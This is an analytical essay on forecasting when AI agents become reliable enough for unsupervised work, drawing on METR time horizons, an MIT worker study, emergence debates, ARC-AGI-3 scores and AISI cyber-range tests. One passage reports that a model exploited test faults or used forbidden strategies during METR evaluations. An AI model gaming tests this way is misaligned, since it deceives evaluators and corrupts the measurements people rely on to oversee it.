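GPT-5 has a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that the model succeeded on every attempt at about a third of them, failed on every attempt at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. How long a task takes a person is evidently only a rough guide to how hard it is for an agent.

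This variation can produce a falling failure rate even if no agent ever recovers from a mistake. Suppose an agent has a half-life of one hour on half of its tasks and ten hours on the other half. Each group follows Ord's original model exactly. When a tester mixes the two groups, the 50% horizon is 2.6 hours and the 80% horizon is 38 minutes, about a quarter as long. The agent fails most of the hard tasks early, so the attempts still going after a few hours are mainly at easy tasks, and the failure rate seems to drop.

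Ord pointed out this possibility in his 2025 paper and noted that METR's human results combine people of different ability, which would have the same effect. Hamilton's suggestion that humans correct their errors better than agents do may still be true, but the low human value of *k* is weak evidence for it. If agents recover well from errors, a forecaster should expect them to do better on long jobs than the half-life model implies. If the tasks merely vary in difficulty, the firm should find out which cases are hard and forecast those separately.

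### The MIT worker study

All of these curves come from software and research tasks. Mertens and colleagues measured success across ordinary jobs. They used GPT-4 to select tasks from the US Department of Labor's list where a language model could cut the time needed by at least 10%. GPT-5 then wrote realistic examples of each task, each about 150 words long and containing all the information needed to do it. Forty-one models released between June 2023 and August 2025 answered in at most 700 words. People with at least six months' experience in the occupation each rated five answers and were not told that an AI had written them.

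On the nine-point scale, answers rated 1 to 3 needed substantial or complete rework, and those rated 4 to 6 were useful after editing. A 7 meant a manager would accept the answer unedited as minimally sufficient, an 8 meant it was of average quality, and a 9 meant it was superior. In the main results, ratings of 7 or above count as success.

The first version of the study, from spring 2026, used more than 17,000 ratings covering over 3,000 tasks. Success on tasks that take people three to four hours rose from about 50% in the second quarter of 2024 to about 65% in the third quarter of 2025. If the trend continued, models would succeed on most text-based tasks 80% to 95% of the time by 2029, and near-perfect success would take several more years. The researchers have since expanded the data to 60,845 ratings covering 6,648 tasks. In the expanded data, success starts higher and rises a little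 more slowly, from about 57% to 69% on a three-and-a-half-hour task over the same period.

The length of task a model can complete depends heavily on the standard of quality. In the second quarter of 2024, the best models gave a minimally sufficient answer half the time on tasks of about three hours. When the standard was average quality, that length dropped to nine minutes. A firm that wants work as good as its staff's should use the stricter standard, which models are further from meeting.

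The length of a task made surprisingly little difference. In the pooled data, a task ten times as long had log-odds of success about 0.27 lower, a drop of six or seven percentage points from a starting rate of 60%. When Mertens and colleagues ran the same analysis on METR's data, the log-odds fell by 1.08, four times as much. The drop was largest in personal care and service, and too small to distinguish from zero in office and administrative support.

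### Why the two curves differ

The researchers tested several explanations for the difference in slope. METR's tasks include some that take seconds, and nearly every model succeeds on those, but removing the shortest tasks only reduced the slope from 1.08 to 0.99. Workers may also have misjudged how long tasks take, which would weaken any measured relationship between length and success. In a simulation, such errors could explain the difference only if the typical estimate was off by a factor of 5.5. The workers would have to be far worse at estimating than METR's own researchers, who are typically off by a factor of about two.

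More of the difference probably comes from the tasks themselves. METR chooses tasks that can't be split into independent pieces. It would count a thousand one-hour math problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, while an office worker might well call them one very long task. Long tasks in METR's set therefore tend to be long chains of dependent steps, and a program marks the result as right or wrong. Much office work has no single right answer, and a longer task may just be more of the same work.

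There are also reasons to doubt the flat curve. If the whole brief fits into 150 words and the answer into 700, the model probably hasn't done a week's work, even if the rater estimated that the task would take a week. The models also wrote a single answer and didn't have to act over many steps, where errors can compound. Raters disagree and make mistakes, and random mistakes in the ratings flatten the curve by pulling every success rate toward the middle. The study is good evidence about drafting and advising, but weaker evidence about an agent that issues refunds.

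The improvement in success rates is more useful to a forecaster than the doubling time of the task length that models can handle. The first version of the MIT study put that doubling time at 3.8 months, almost the same as METR's recent 3.6, but this is a coincidence and could mislead. When a curve is nearly flat, a tiny improvement in success moves the 50% point a very long way, as Mertens and colleagues warn. METR considers a time horizon meaningless if the slope is below 0.25 log-odds per doubling of task length, and the slope in the MIT study is about 0.08.

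### From a slope to a date

Progress in log-odds is easier to extrapolate than progress in percentages, because a steady trend stays a straight line as success approaches 100%. In the first version of the MIT study, success on tasks of three to four hours rose from 50% (log-odds of 0) to 65% (log-odds of 0.62) in a year and a quarter. The log-odds therefore rose by about 0.5 a year.

The unreviewed refund agent becomes cheaper than doing the work by hand at a success rate of 96.25%, or log-odds of 3.24. Rising from 0.62 to that level takes 5.3 years, until the end of 2030. The firm should stop reviewing at a success rate of 98.96%, or log-odds of 4.55. Reaching that level from 0.62 takes almost eight years, until the middle of 2033. With the expanded data, the log-odds rise by 0.41 a year and the dates move to mid-2031 and late 2034.

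METR's curve gives a much faster rise. With a slope of 0.6, each doubling of the time horizon adds 0.6 to the log-odds of success on a task of fixed length. That comes to about 1.0 a year if horizons double every seven months, or 2.0 if they double every 3.6 months.

| Basis for the rate | Log-odds per year | Years from 31% to 98.96% | Years from 90% to 98.96% |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT study, expanded data | 0.41 | 13.0 | 5.7 |
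| MIT study, first version | 0.5 | 10.8 | 4.8 |
| METR slope, doubling every 7 months | 1.0 | 5.2 | 2.3 |
| METR slope, doubling every 3.6 months | 2.0 | 2.7 | 1.2 |

Most of the disagreement over whether change will be gradual is about which row applies. Even in the fastest row, if the firm tracked the success rate, it would have more than a year of warning between an agent that gets 90% of refunds right and one it can leave to work alone.

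### Why one function may not follow the average

Average success over thousands of tasks can rise gradually even if success at each kind of task rises abruptly. If ten kinds of work each went from almost certain failure to almost certain success within two years, with their starts staggered a year apart, average success would rise by about ten percentage points a year through the middle of the period. Mertens and colleagues found a rise of 8 to 11 points a year. Their data don't show that tasks improved this way, and most broad job families did improve by similar amounts. But a job family such as office support covers hundreds of different tasks, so success at a single refund desk could still rise much faster than its family's average.

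The change can be abrupt even within the desk. If the agent that fails on every foreign-currency refund, 5% of requests, gets 99.5% of the others right, its overall success rate is 94.5%. Improving on the other requests alone could never raise that rate above 95%. If the next model gets 90% of the foreign refunds right, the overall rate jumps to 99.0%, past both thresholds. Extrapolating from the desk's earlier overall results would not have predicted this jump, but a separate record for each type of request would at least have shown that the agent was failing on foreign refunds.

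The average could also be too optimistic. If raters reject 3% of good answers through haste or personal taste, measured success can't exceed 97%, so it will never reach 98.96% even if a straight-line projection does. An answer that a manager would accept may also contain a wrong amount that the manager didn't check. And a function can have a few cases that no model handles for years, so that its success rate levels off at about the point where the trend line crosses the threshold.

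### Whether newer models have moved faster

The MIT trend ends with models released in August 2025, and progress seems to have sped up since then. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside examination of this apparent speedup. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR estimated capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate properly. The estimate is consistent with the fall in METR's doubling time from seven months to the 3.6 months that Kinniment and colleagues report.

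Mertens and colleagues called their projection an upper bound because it assumed progress would continue at the pace of the previous two years. That description now looks doubtful. If the rate in the worked example had doubled from late 2025, the agent would reach 98.96% around mid-2029 instead of mid-2033. Multiplying the rate by 1.3 to 3, which is METR's range, would put the date between spring 2028 and autumn 2031.

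Those dates assume that progress on ordinary work sped up as much as progress on benchmarks did. Naam gives a reason to doubt this. Between June and October 2026, the length of the real internal tasks that OpenAI's models could complete with 80% success grew far more slowly than an extrapolation of METR's trend implied.

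## Checking whether past jumps came from the models or from the scoring

All the dates so far assume that success climbs along a smooth curve. But on some tests, the best model fails at everything, and its successor passes a few months later. Even the fastest of the smooth curves gives the refund firm a year or more of warning, but the firm could get much less if the models really improved that abruptly. If the scoring made steady progress look abrupt, a better measurement might have shown the change coming.

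### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers first had this argument about tasks such as arithmetic. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected tasks on which small models did no better than chance and larger ones did much better. It called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. For example, the smaller versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 got almost no short sums right, but the score rose sharply at 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training).

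Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the scoring produced most of these jumps. An arithmetic test usually gives a point only if the whole answer is right. Suppose the answers have five digits, mistakes in the digits are independent, and five models of increasing size improve in equal steps.

| Model | Digits right | Whole answers right |
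|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0.03% |
| 2 | 40% | 1% |
| 3 | 60% | 8% |
| 4 | 80% | 33% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% |

This is the same multiplication as in the chain of 50 steps. A small test makes the jump look even sharper, because the second model has a better than one-in-three chance of scoring zero on 100 questions. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave GPT-3 models credit for partly right answers, progress became smooth. When they used a larger test, even the small models scored better than chance. They also found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-bench, a large collection of tasks from many contributors, appeared under just two scoring rules, exact match and multiple choice.

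Wei and colleagues had mentioned in 2022 that the scoring might be producing the jumps. Wei later replied on a personal blog that someone who asks for a sum wants the right number, and a nearly right answer is no use. That seems correct, and it applies to refunds too. A payment to an account number with one wrong digit doesn't reach the customer, and the firm saves money only on refunds that are right in every respect. So the jump in fully correct answers matters to the firm even if it comes entirely from multiplying the chances of getting each digit right. But a firm that had been counting correct digits would have seen the jump coming.

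Picking the right partial score in advance is harder. Schaeffer and colleagues already knew which models could add. A firm that tracked the politeness of its agent's replies might also see smooth progress, but it would learn nothing about whether the payments were right.

Some jumps remain when the scoring changes. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues found tasks on which models stayed at chance, even with continuous scores, until their pretraining loss, a measure of how badly they predict text, fell below a certain level. Multiple-choice tests have a separate problem, which Schaeffer and colleagues described in a second paper in 2024. The model's answer is the option it gives the highest probability, so the result also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability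 of 20% and a wrong one 25%, and its successor gives the right answer 30%. The successor gains the point if the wrong answer has risen to 28%, but not if it has risen to 35%. A forecaster who tracks only the right answer's probability can't tell these cases apart.

The philosopher Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, thinks the argument about scoring misses the point. Havlík views a neural network as a complex nonlinear system, like those in physics or biology, whose abilities come from many simple parts working together and so can't be derived from the behavior of single neurons. Havlík concludes that it is practically impossible to predict when an ability will appear in a network. One piece of evidence is an experiment in which changing a single starting weight by about one part in ten billion affected a network as much as starting again from random weights.

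This is good evidence that nobody can predict the details of a network, but much weaker evidence that nobody can predict its test scores. Two networks that start from different random weights usually end up with similar accuracy, even though their details differ. Several groups have tested whether scores are predictable.

### Predicting an ability before it appears

OpenAI made the best-known prediction before GPT-4 finished training, and published it in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). The company wanted to know how GPT-4 would do on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. It trained much smaller models in the same way, the largest of them with about a thousandth of GPT-4's computing power, and let each one try every problem many times. A small model that solves a problem once in a thousand tries is useless as a programmer, but an improvement to once in a hundred is measurable.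 OpenAI assumed that

average of −ln(pass rate) = *a* × *C*^(−*k*),

where *C* is the computing power used in training, and *a* and *k* are constants fitted to the small models. For instance, if ten times the computing power halves the left-hand side, a pass rate of 1% becomes 10%, then 32%, then 56%.

The researchers sorted the problems into six groups by difficulty. The prediction was very accurate for the group they published in detail and nearly as good for the others, though GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems. They left out the 15 hardest problems, which is a serious limitation for anyone worried about surprises, because a new ability would be most likely to show up on problems that small models never solve.

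The method also assumes that the large model is a bigger version of the small ones. That assumption failed on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles from 2019. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), by the ARC Prize Foundation, the nonprofit that runs the test, reports that models that answer without reasoning first still do badly on those puzzles, however much developers have scaled up their training. Scores rose only with OpenAI's o1 and o3, which reason at length before answering, so a curve fitted to the earlier models would have missed the rise.

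Outsiders seldom have a family of small models to experiment on, so in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto used about a hundred public models. They found that a few underlying factors explained most of the differences in the models' benchmark scores. They then used the weaker models to fit an S-shaped curve relating those factors to scores on a harder task, and checked the curve on stronger models. The curves predicted several supposedly emergent abilities, as well as GPT-4's performance as an agent based on its scores on simpler tests. This is the approach a business can most easily use, but it needs some weak models that already score above zero on the harder task, because otherwise there is nothing to fit.

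In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), Snell, Wallace and colleagues found a partial way to predict abilities before they appear. They trained small models further on examples of the task being tested. These models began to beat chance at a smaller size than models that had only seen a few examples in the prompt, and training on more examples lowered that size further. The researchers measured this shift for different amounts of data and extrapolated back to a model with no such training. On four language benchmarks, they could in some cases predict whether an ability would appear in models trained with up to four times the computing power. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power used in frontier training runs was growing four- to fivefold a year, so this method would have given about a year's notice at best.

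These are successes that researchers chose to publish. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) looked at a wider set of cases in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*. Only 39% of the 46 tasks showed smooth, predictable improvement as pretraining loss fell. On the others, performance was noisy, got worse, showed no trend or rose suddenly. Small changes to the experiment could also change which pattern appeared.

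Later results are more encouraging, at least for the companies that train the models. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025), Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues predicted accuracy well with a simple formula when they held the ratio of training data to model size fixed. In *Unveiling Downstream Performance Scaling of LLMs* (2025), Xu, Chen and colleagues grouped test questions by how performance on them changed with scale and extrapolated only the predictable groups. They then estimated the full scores of a 70-billion-parameter model, with an average error below two percentage points across eight benchmarks.

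The difference probably comes from how much the forecaster controls. OpenAI could hold its training method constant and run small models thousands of times. The refund firm sees a new model every few months, from several companies, and isn't told how its training differs from the last one's. Its position is closer to the one Lourie and colleagues describe, so it shouldn't expect a curve fitted to five or six releases to be as accurate as OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-4.

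### From under 1% to 70% on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small puzzle games that come without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, human testers could solve every game, and every leading model scored below 1%. The table gives later scores on the standard setup, with their log-odds.

| Model | Score | Log-odds |
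|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | −5.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | −2.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | −0.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | +0.5 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 70.3% | +0.9 |

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports the first score. The Decoder reported Opus 5's score, which was four times the previous record.

Scoring explains some of the apparent suddenness. For each level, ARC-AGI-3 divides the human baseline number of moves by the number the player used, then squares the result. An agent that needs ten times as many moves as the baseline gets 1%, one that needs five times as many gets 4%, and one that needs twice as many gets 25%. An agent can therefore become five times as efficient and still get a low score. People also lose points under this rule. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates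 that the average human tester scored 48%.

But a more lenient scoring rule wouldn't have given much warning in March. Even by late July, none of the leading models on the official leaderboard had got past the first level of one of the games. That level is a tutorial that random moves can sometimes solve, so a count of finished levels would also have been close to zero.

GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in the summer. Measured in log-odds, half of the rise from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6 Astra had happened by then, though this is only a rough guide because the score isn't a success rate. The step is barely visible on an ordinary chart, and most readers would have taken 7.8% as a sign that the problem was still far from solved. A forecaster who took the step seriously would have had perhaps two months' notice of GPT-6 Astra's higher score.

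OpenAI's researchers thought it odd that GPT-5.6 Sol could barely play the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles when it had solved long-standing problems in mathematics and finished a Pokémon game. They found that the official test software deleted the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long, so Sol had to work out each game again at every turn. When the researchers kept its reasoning and summarized older material, its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. A general index such as the ECI couldn't have predicted a score on ARC-AGI-3 while every model was near zero, but Sol's very low score on one test, despite its strong results elsewhere, was a good reason to check the test.

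The setup can't explain the 55-point rise in score from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, because both were scored on the standard setup. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra scored 99.9% on a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, 37 points higher than on the standard one. Comparing Sol's official 7.8% with Astra's 99.9% would therefore combine the effects of the model and the setup. GPT-6.2 Astra's later 100%, which Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026*, also came from the adapted setup.

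The adapted setup is probably the better guide for a business, because OpenAI uses the same two settings in its own products. The standard setup is better for comparing companies. François Chollet, who designed the benchmark, told The Decoder that different settings create "a potential parity issue" but are acceptable if testers report the settings and the cost.

Practice on similar puzzles could also have produced some of the gain. The ARC Prize Foundation believes this happened with the two earlier versions of the test. In one check, Google's Gemini 3 used the benchmark's own code for colors in its reasoning, though the prompt hadn't mentioned it. The third version keeps its scoring games hidden, and the designers tried to make every game different from the rest. That makes practice less useful, but developers had about five months to learn from 25 public games. If practice did raise the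 scores, they would be weaker evidence of how well an agent would handle a firm's unfamiliar software.

### None to all on a simulated company network

The second jump looks even more abrupt. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, builds simulated company networks and checks whether a model can break into them without human help. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) gives results for the hardest network so far. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, while both Astra models succeeded in every run that finished. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) puts the number of finished runs at 11 for GPT-6 Astra and 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra. AISI's chief executive had expected the network to hold for much longer.

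AISI switched off the models' safeguards, and no security team was defending the network. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. These conditions limit what we can conclude about real companies from the result. If all three models were tested under the same conditions, the conditions don't explain the difference between them, though Sol might have succeeded with more time, a larger budget or different prompts.

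"None to all" overstates what a dozen runs can show. A model with a true success rate of 76% would still succeed 11 times in a row about 5% of the time. If Sol had 12 attempts, a true success rate of 22% would give it about the same chance of failing them all. The results are therefore compatible with a rise from roughly 22% to 76%, which is 2.4 in log-odds, or with a far larger one.

A test with more tasks gives a better idea of the size of the jump. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular tried the models on 226 challenges of varying difficulty. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 (15%) and GPT-6 Astra solved 86 (38%), a rise of about 1.2 in log-odds. This is a large improvement, but not a jump from nothing to everything. AISI's network showed such a jump because it was a single task whose difficulty happened to lie between the two models' abilities.

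Even the smaller figure, a rise of 2.4 between two models released about two months apart, is more than the fastest curve in the previous section rises in a year (2.0). A rise of that size would take the refund agent from 90% to just past 98.96%, the level at which the firm should stop reviewing, in a single release. There is no evidence that refund handling has ever improved that fast, and computer security is easier to train for because a machine can check whether an attempt worked. But the possibility deserves some weight in the forecast.

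Partial scores did give warning of a jump on an older and easier AISI network, where the full attack takes 32 steps. Claude Opus 4.6 never finished the attack, but Bowley's *AI "Watershed Moment" or expensive pen tester?* cites AISI data showing that it completed 15.6 steps on average and 22 in its best run. The next notable model, Claude Mythos Preview, finished the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts. This would have looked like a sudden breakthrough to someone who counted only completed attacks, even though Opus 4.6 was already getting about halfway on average.

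Nobody had earlier scores to extrapolate for the new network, because OpenAI's two Astra models solved it the first time AISI used it. The closest thing to a general index was AISI's time horizon for security tasks. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this horizon doubled every eight months, and in February 2026, every 4.7 months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported in May that the two newest models had gone well beyond both trends. By then the tasks were almost too easy to measure further progress. Only six took an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time.

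AISI knew, and said publicly, that progress was fast and getting faster. It didn't know how far away the new network was, and Thesis9 notes that it still can't put a number on how much harder that network is than the old one. Without that number, forecasters can't use the trend to predict a date. AISI had warned in May that its evidence did not show when AI would reach any particular threshold.

### Checks on a reported jump

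A forecaster who hears that a model has gone from failing to passing should look first for a continuous score, preferably one chosen before the result came in. For refunds, this could be separate figures for how often the agent found the right customer, applied the right policy, calculated the right amount and paid the right account. If these figures rose steadily before the jump, they can help predict the next one. If they were also flat, as scores were on ARC-AGI-3 in the spring, the forecaster has no trend to use and should give a wide range of dates.

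The mix of difficulty in the test matters nearly as much. An improvement of 2.4 in log-odds raises success from 22% to 76% on one kind of task, from 1% to 10% on a harder kind, and from 95% to 99.5% on an easy kind. The score would rise by 54 points on a test made up entirely of the first kind, but by 23 points on an equal mix of all three. A firm whose cases are mostly easy might hardly notice the new model, although its error rate on those cases would have fallen by nine-tenths.

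Changes in the setup can affect scores more than improvements in the model do, so it helps to check whether the old model was also run on the new software. The way testers scored cheating matters too. METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol exploited faults in the tests, or used forbidden strategies, more often than any other public model it had evaluated with its standard software. The model's time horizon was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored those attempts. A chart that includes only one of these figures could show a modest jump or an enormous one, depending on which was chosen. The lowest figure is the most sensible one for forecasting unsupervised work, because an agent that breaks the rules to complete a refund has not done the job.

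Testers also differ in how many tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes) they let a model use. AISI limits each task in its time-horizon tests to 2.5 million tokens so that results stay comparable over the years. On its simulated networks it has allowed up to 100 million, and it thinks scores would keep rising beyond that, especially for recent models. A higher score may therefore reflect a higher token limit, so forecasters should compare models at the same limit. Higher effort settings don't always cost more, however. On the standard ARC-AGI-3 setup, GPT-6 Astra scored 38.6% for about $48,000 at medium effort and 62.7% for about $26,000 at maximum effort, because it needed fewer moves.

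Cost per success can also cross a threshold after models can already do the task. Bowley estimated that Mythos Preview cost about $2,900 to $3,500 for each completed attack on the 32-step network, somewhat more than a human expert would charge. Later in the year, GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost on the harder network was $168, compared with $429 for GPT-6 Astra, though pass rates alone would show no difference between the two.

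The forecaster should also check which models the testers left out. A chart of only OpenAI's models on ARC-AGI-3 jumps from 7.8% to 62.7%, but Claude Opus 5 scored between the two. AISI has not yet published results on its new network for any other company's models, and some of those may succeed half the time. Versions of a model released under the same name can also perform differently. A later version of Mythos Preview finished the 32-step attack in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3. A firm that tests every release on the same sample of its own refunds, including the cheaper models it doesn't plan to use, will see smaller jumps than one that tests a new flagship once a year.

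## Extending a benchmark trend to a date

A firm that has tested every model release on its own refunds can extrapolate from those results. Few firms have such a record, so most forecasters use a published trend, usually METR's series of time horizons. The series goes back to models from 2019 and is measured in hours of skilled human work, which are easier to relate to a job than a percentage score.

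### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) describes the original method, which METR has since changed only in details. The researchers started with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and computer security. The shortest tasks, such as picking out the shell script from four file names, take seconds. One nine-minute task is to fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation, and one eight-hour task is to speed up a program for testing trading strategies by a factor of 30.

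METR then hired skilled people, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as quickly as they could. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. People made more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. For 21 tasks METR had no human times and used researchers' estimates.

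Each agent tries every task several times, about eight in the original study and METR now uses six. Each attempt counts as a pass or a fail. Where a task has a continuous score, the pass mark is roughly what a skilled human achieved. Staff also check suspicious runs for cheating. METR then fits an S-shaped logistic curve to each agent's results:

log-odds of success = *β* × ln(*h*/*t*)

Here *t* is the length of the task, and *h* and *β* are two numbers that METR fits for each agent. When *t* equals *h*, the log-odds are zero and the agent succeeds half the time, so *h* is the 50% horizon. A larger *β* means that success falls faster as tasks get longer. For any other success rate *p*, METR calculates the horizon as

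*h* × (1/*p* − 1)^(1/*β*).

For 80% success, the first bracketed term is 1/4. If *β* is 0.87, the log-odds of success fall by 0.6 each time task length doubles, and the 80% horizon is about a fifth of the 50% horizon.

The last step is to plot the logarithm of each horizon against the model's release date and fit a straight line. A straight line on that chart means a constant doubling time. Kwa and colleagues got 207 days, about seven months, with a 95% range of 166 to 240 days. The 80% horizons doubled every 204 days.

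The uncertainty about any single model's horizon is much larger, but most of it is common to all the models. If METR happened to pick tasks that are easy for AI, every model's horizon comes out too long, and the trend line moves up without getting steeper. Kwa and colleagues therefore trust the slope more than any one model's estimated horizon.

### What a time horizon does not mean

A two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of a task, not how long an agent can work alone. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean that an agent can do everything a person can do in two hours. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable tasks.

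The person in the definition is also a newcomer, like a freelancer on the first day. When METR compared contractors with its own staff on a small set of fixes to its code, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. If that ratio held elsewhere, a job that takes a firm's experienced bookkeeper two hours would count as 10 to 36 hours on METR's scale. A forecaster who timed the firm's own staff and looked up that time on METR's chart would therefore predict much too early a date for an agent to be able to do the job.

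### From seven months to 3.6

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, raised the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and re-tested 14 models. It compares the doubling times from the old and new task sets over different periods.

| Models released | Original tasks | January 2026 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 197 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

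The estimated doubling time depends more on the start date than on the tasks. Fitting the whole series gives a doubling time more than twice as long as fitting only the data from 2024 onward. There was already a sign of this in the original paper, where o3, the newest model, lay well above the long-run trend line.

Although the models hadn't changed, the new tasks cut the measured horizons of two GPT-4 versions by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the trend line steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. Nine months later, *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026) found a doubling time of 129 days since 2023 in METR's data, so the estimate for that period has at least been stable.

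In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported a doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, with the best public models reaching a horizon of 27 hours. METR's January figures already included a faster rate, 89 days for models since 2024, so the sequence of seven months, 4.3 months and 3.6 months doesn't establish steady acceleration. A rough check on two models gives slower growth. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about an hour in February 2025, and reaching 27 hours by November 2026 takes 4.75 doublings in at most 21 months, or up to 4.4 months each. The two horizons were measured on different tasks, so this figure is imprecise, but it suggests that 3.6 months is nearer the fast end of the plausible range than the middle.

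Equal steps on METR's scale may not be equally hard either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimated how difficulty for AI rises with human time without assuming a straight line. Difficulty hardly rose between two and 30 minutes, and rose steadily elsewhere. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. GPT-4 had a horizon of about four minutes, so a trend that starts with GPT-4 in 2023 includes that easy stretch and probably overstates how fast horizons can grow beyond 30 minutes.

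### When the tasks run out

To find the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time, METR needs plenty of tasks that the agent fails. By early 2026 it was running short of such tasks. The January set had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14, but METR had timed people on only five of those, and no task was longer than 30 hours. Cotra counted 19 software engineering tasks of more than eight hours, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time.

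When a benchmark is saturated, the horizon depends on a few tasks and on the assumed shape of the curve. Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 12 hours on the full set, but 7 hours 11 minutes when METR left out the tasks it had made public. Almost all the difference came from a handful of machine-learning tasks on which the model did very well. METR found no sign that the model had memorized them, and Anthropic said it hadn't trained on them, so either number is defensible. METR also fixed a mistake in its curve fitting that had raised recent models' horizons. The correction lowered some of them by 20%.

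The 95% range for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, a span of 3.6 doublings, or 13 months of progress at the recent pace. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned on the chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the existing tasks. For some months after that, any extrapolation had to start from either an old model or an unreliable measurement.

METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) had already noted that the original tasks mostly took people eight hours or less, so METR had to build longer ones. According to Newsroom America, the November update added tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer, along with more open-ended ones. The 27-hour figure comes from tasks with checkable answers, so it leaves out the judgment tasks on which the same models did worse.

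Longer tasks are again hard to time, because few people will spend several weeks on a test problem and fewer will finish it. METR found that 80% of its researchers' earlier estimates were within a factor of four of the true length. If the lengths of the longest new tasks are also estimates, the 27-hour figure could be far off even though the benchmark is no longer saturated.

### A reanalysis of the human times

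In November, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* by the LessWrong user ErnestScribbler (2026) examined how much errors in the human times matter for a forecast. METR treats each task's length as exactly known, ignores people who tried and failed, and mixes measured times with guesses. ErnestScribbler calculated how the resulting uncertainty affects the horizons and the trend.

Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons changed more. Counting failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, because successful attempts alone understate the length of tasks that some skilled people can't finish. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower every horizon by a factor of 2.3.

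This supports Kwa and colleagues' view that the slope is more reliable than the level, with one exception that ErnestScribbler couldn't test. If METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, the long tasks look shorter than they would if the people who did the short tasks had done them, and progress has been faster than the chart shows. For example, suppose the people who timed the ten-hour tasks were twice as fast as those who timed the ten-minute tasks. METR would measure 5.9 doublings between the two lengths instead of 6.9, and the true doubling time would be about one-seventh shorter than the published one. METR has the data to check whether more skilled people did the harder tasks.

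### The Epoch Capabilities Index as a second trend

The main alternative to METR's series is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks. Epoch AI gives each model an ability score and each benchmark a difficulty and a steepness, choosing the values that best reproduce the published results. A benchmark from 2023 may be useless for the newest models, but enough models have been run on both old and new benchmarks to link them. The saturation of any single benchmark therefore affects the index less.

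*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that GPT-4o scored 127 on this scale and o3 scored 149. By September 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol was at 162 and GPT-6 Astra at 166. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174, and by then Epoch's score for GPT-6 Astra had risen to 169. Because a model's score can change, a forecaster should use a set of scores published on a single date. Epoch put the trend since September 2024 at about 14 points a year.

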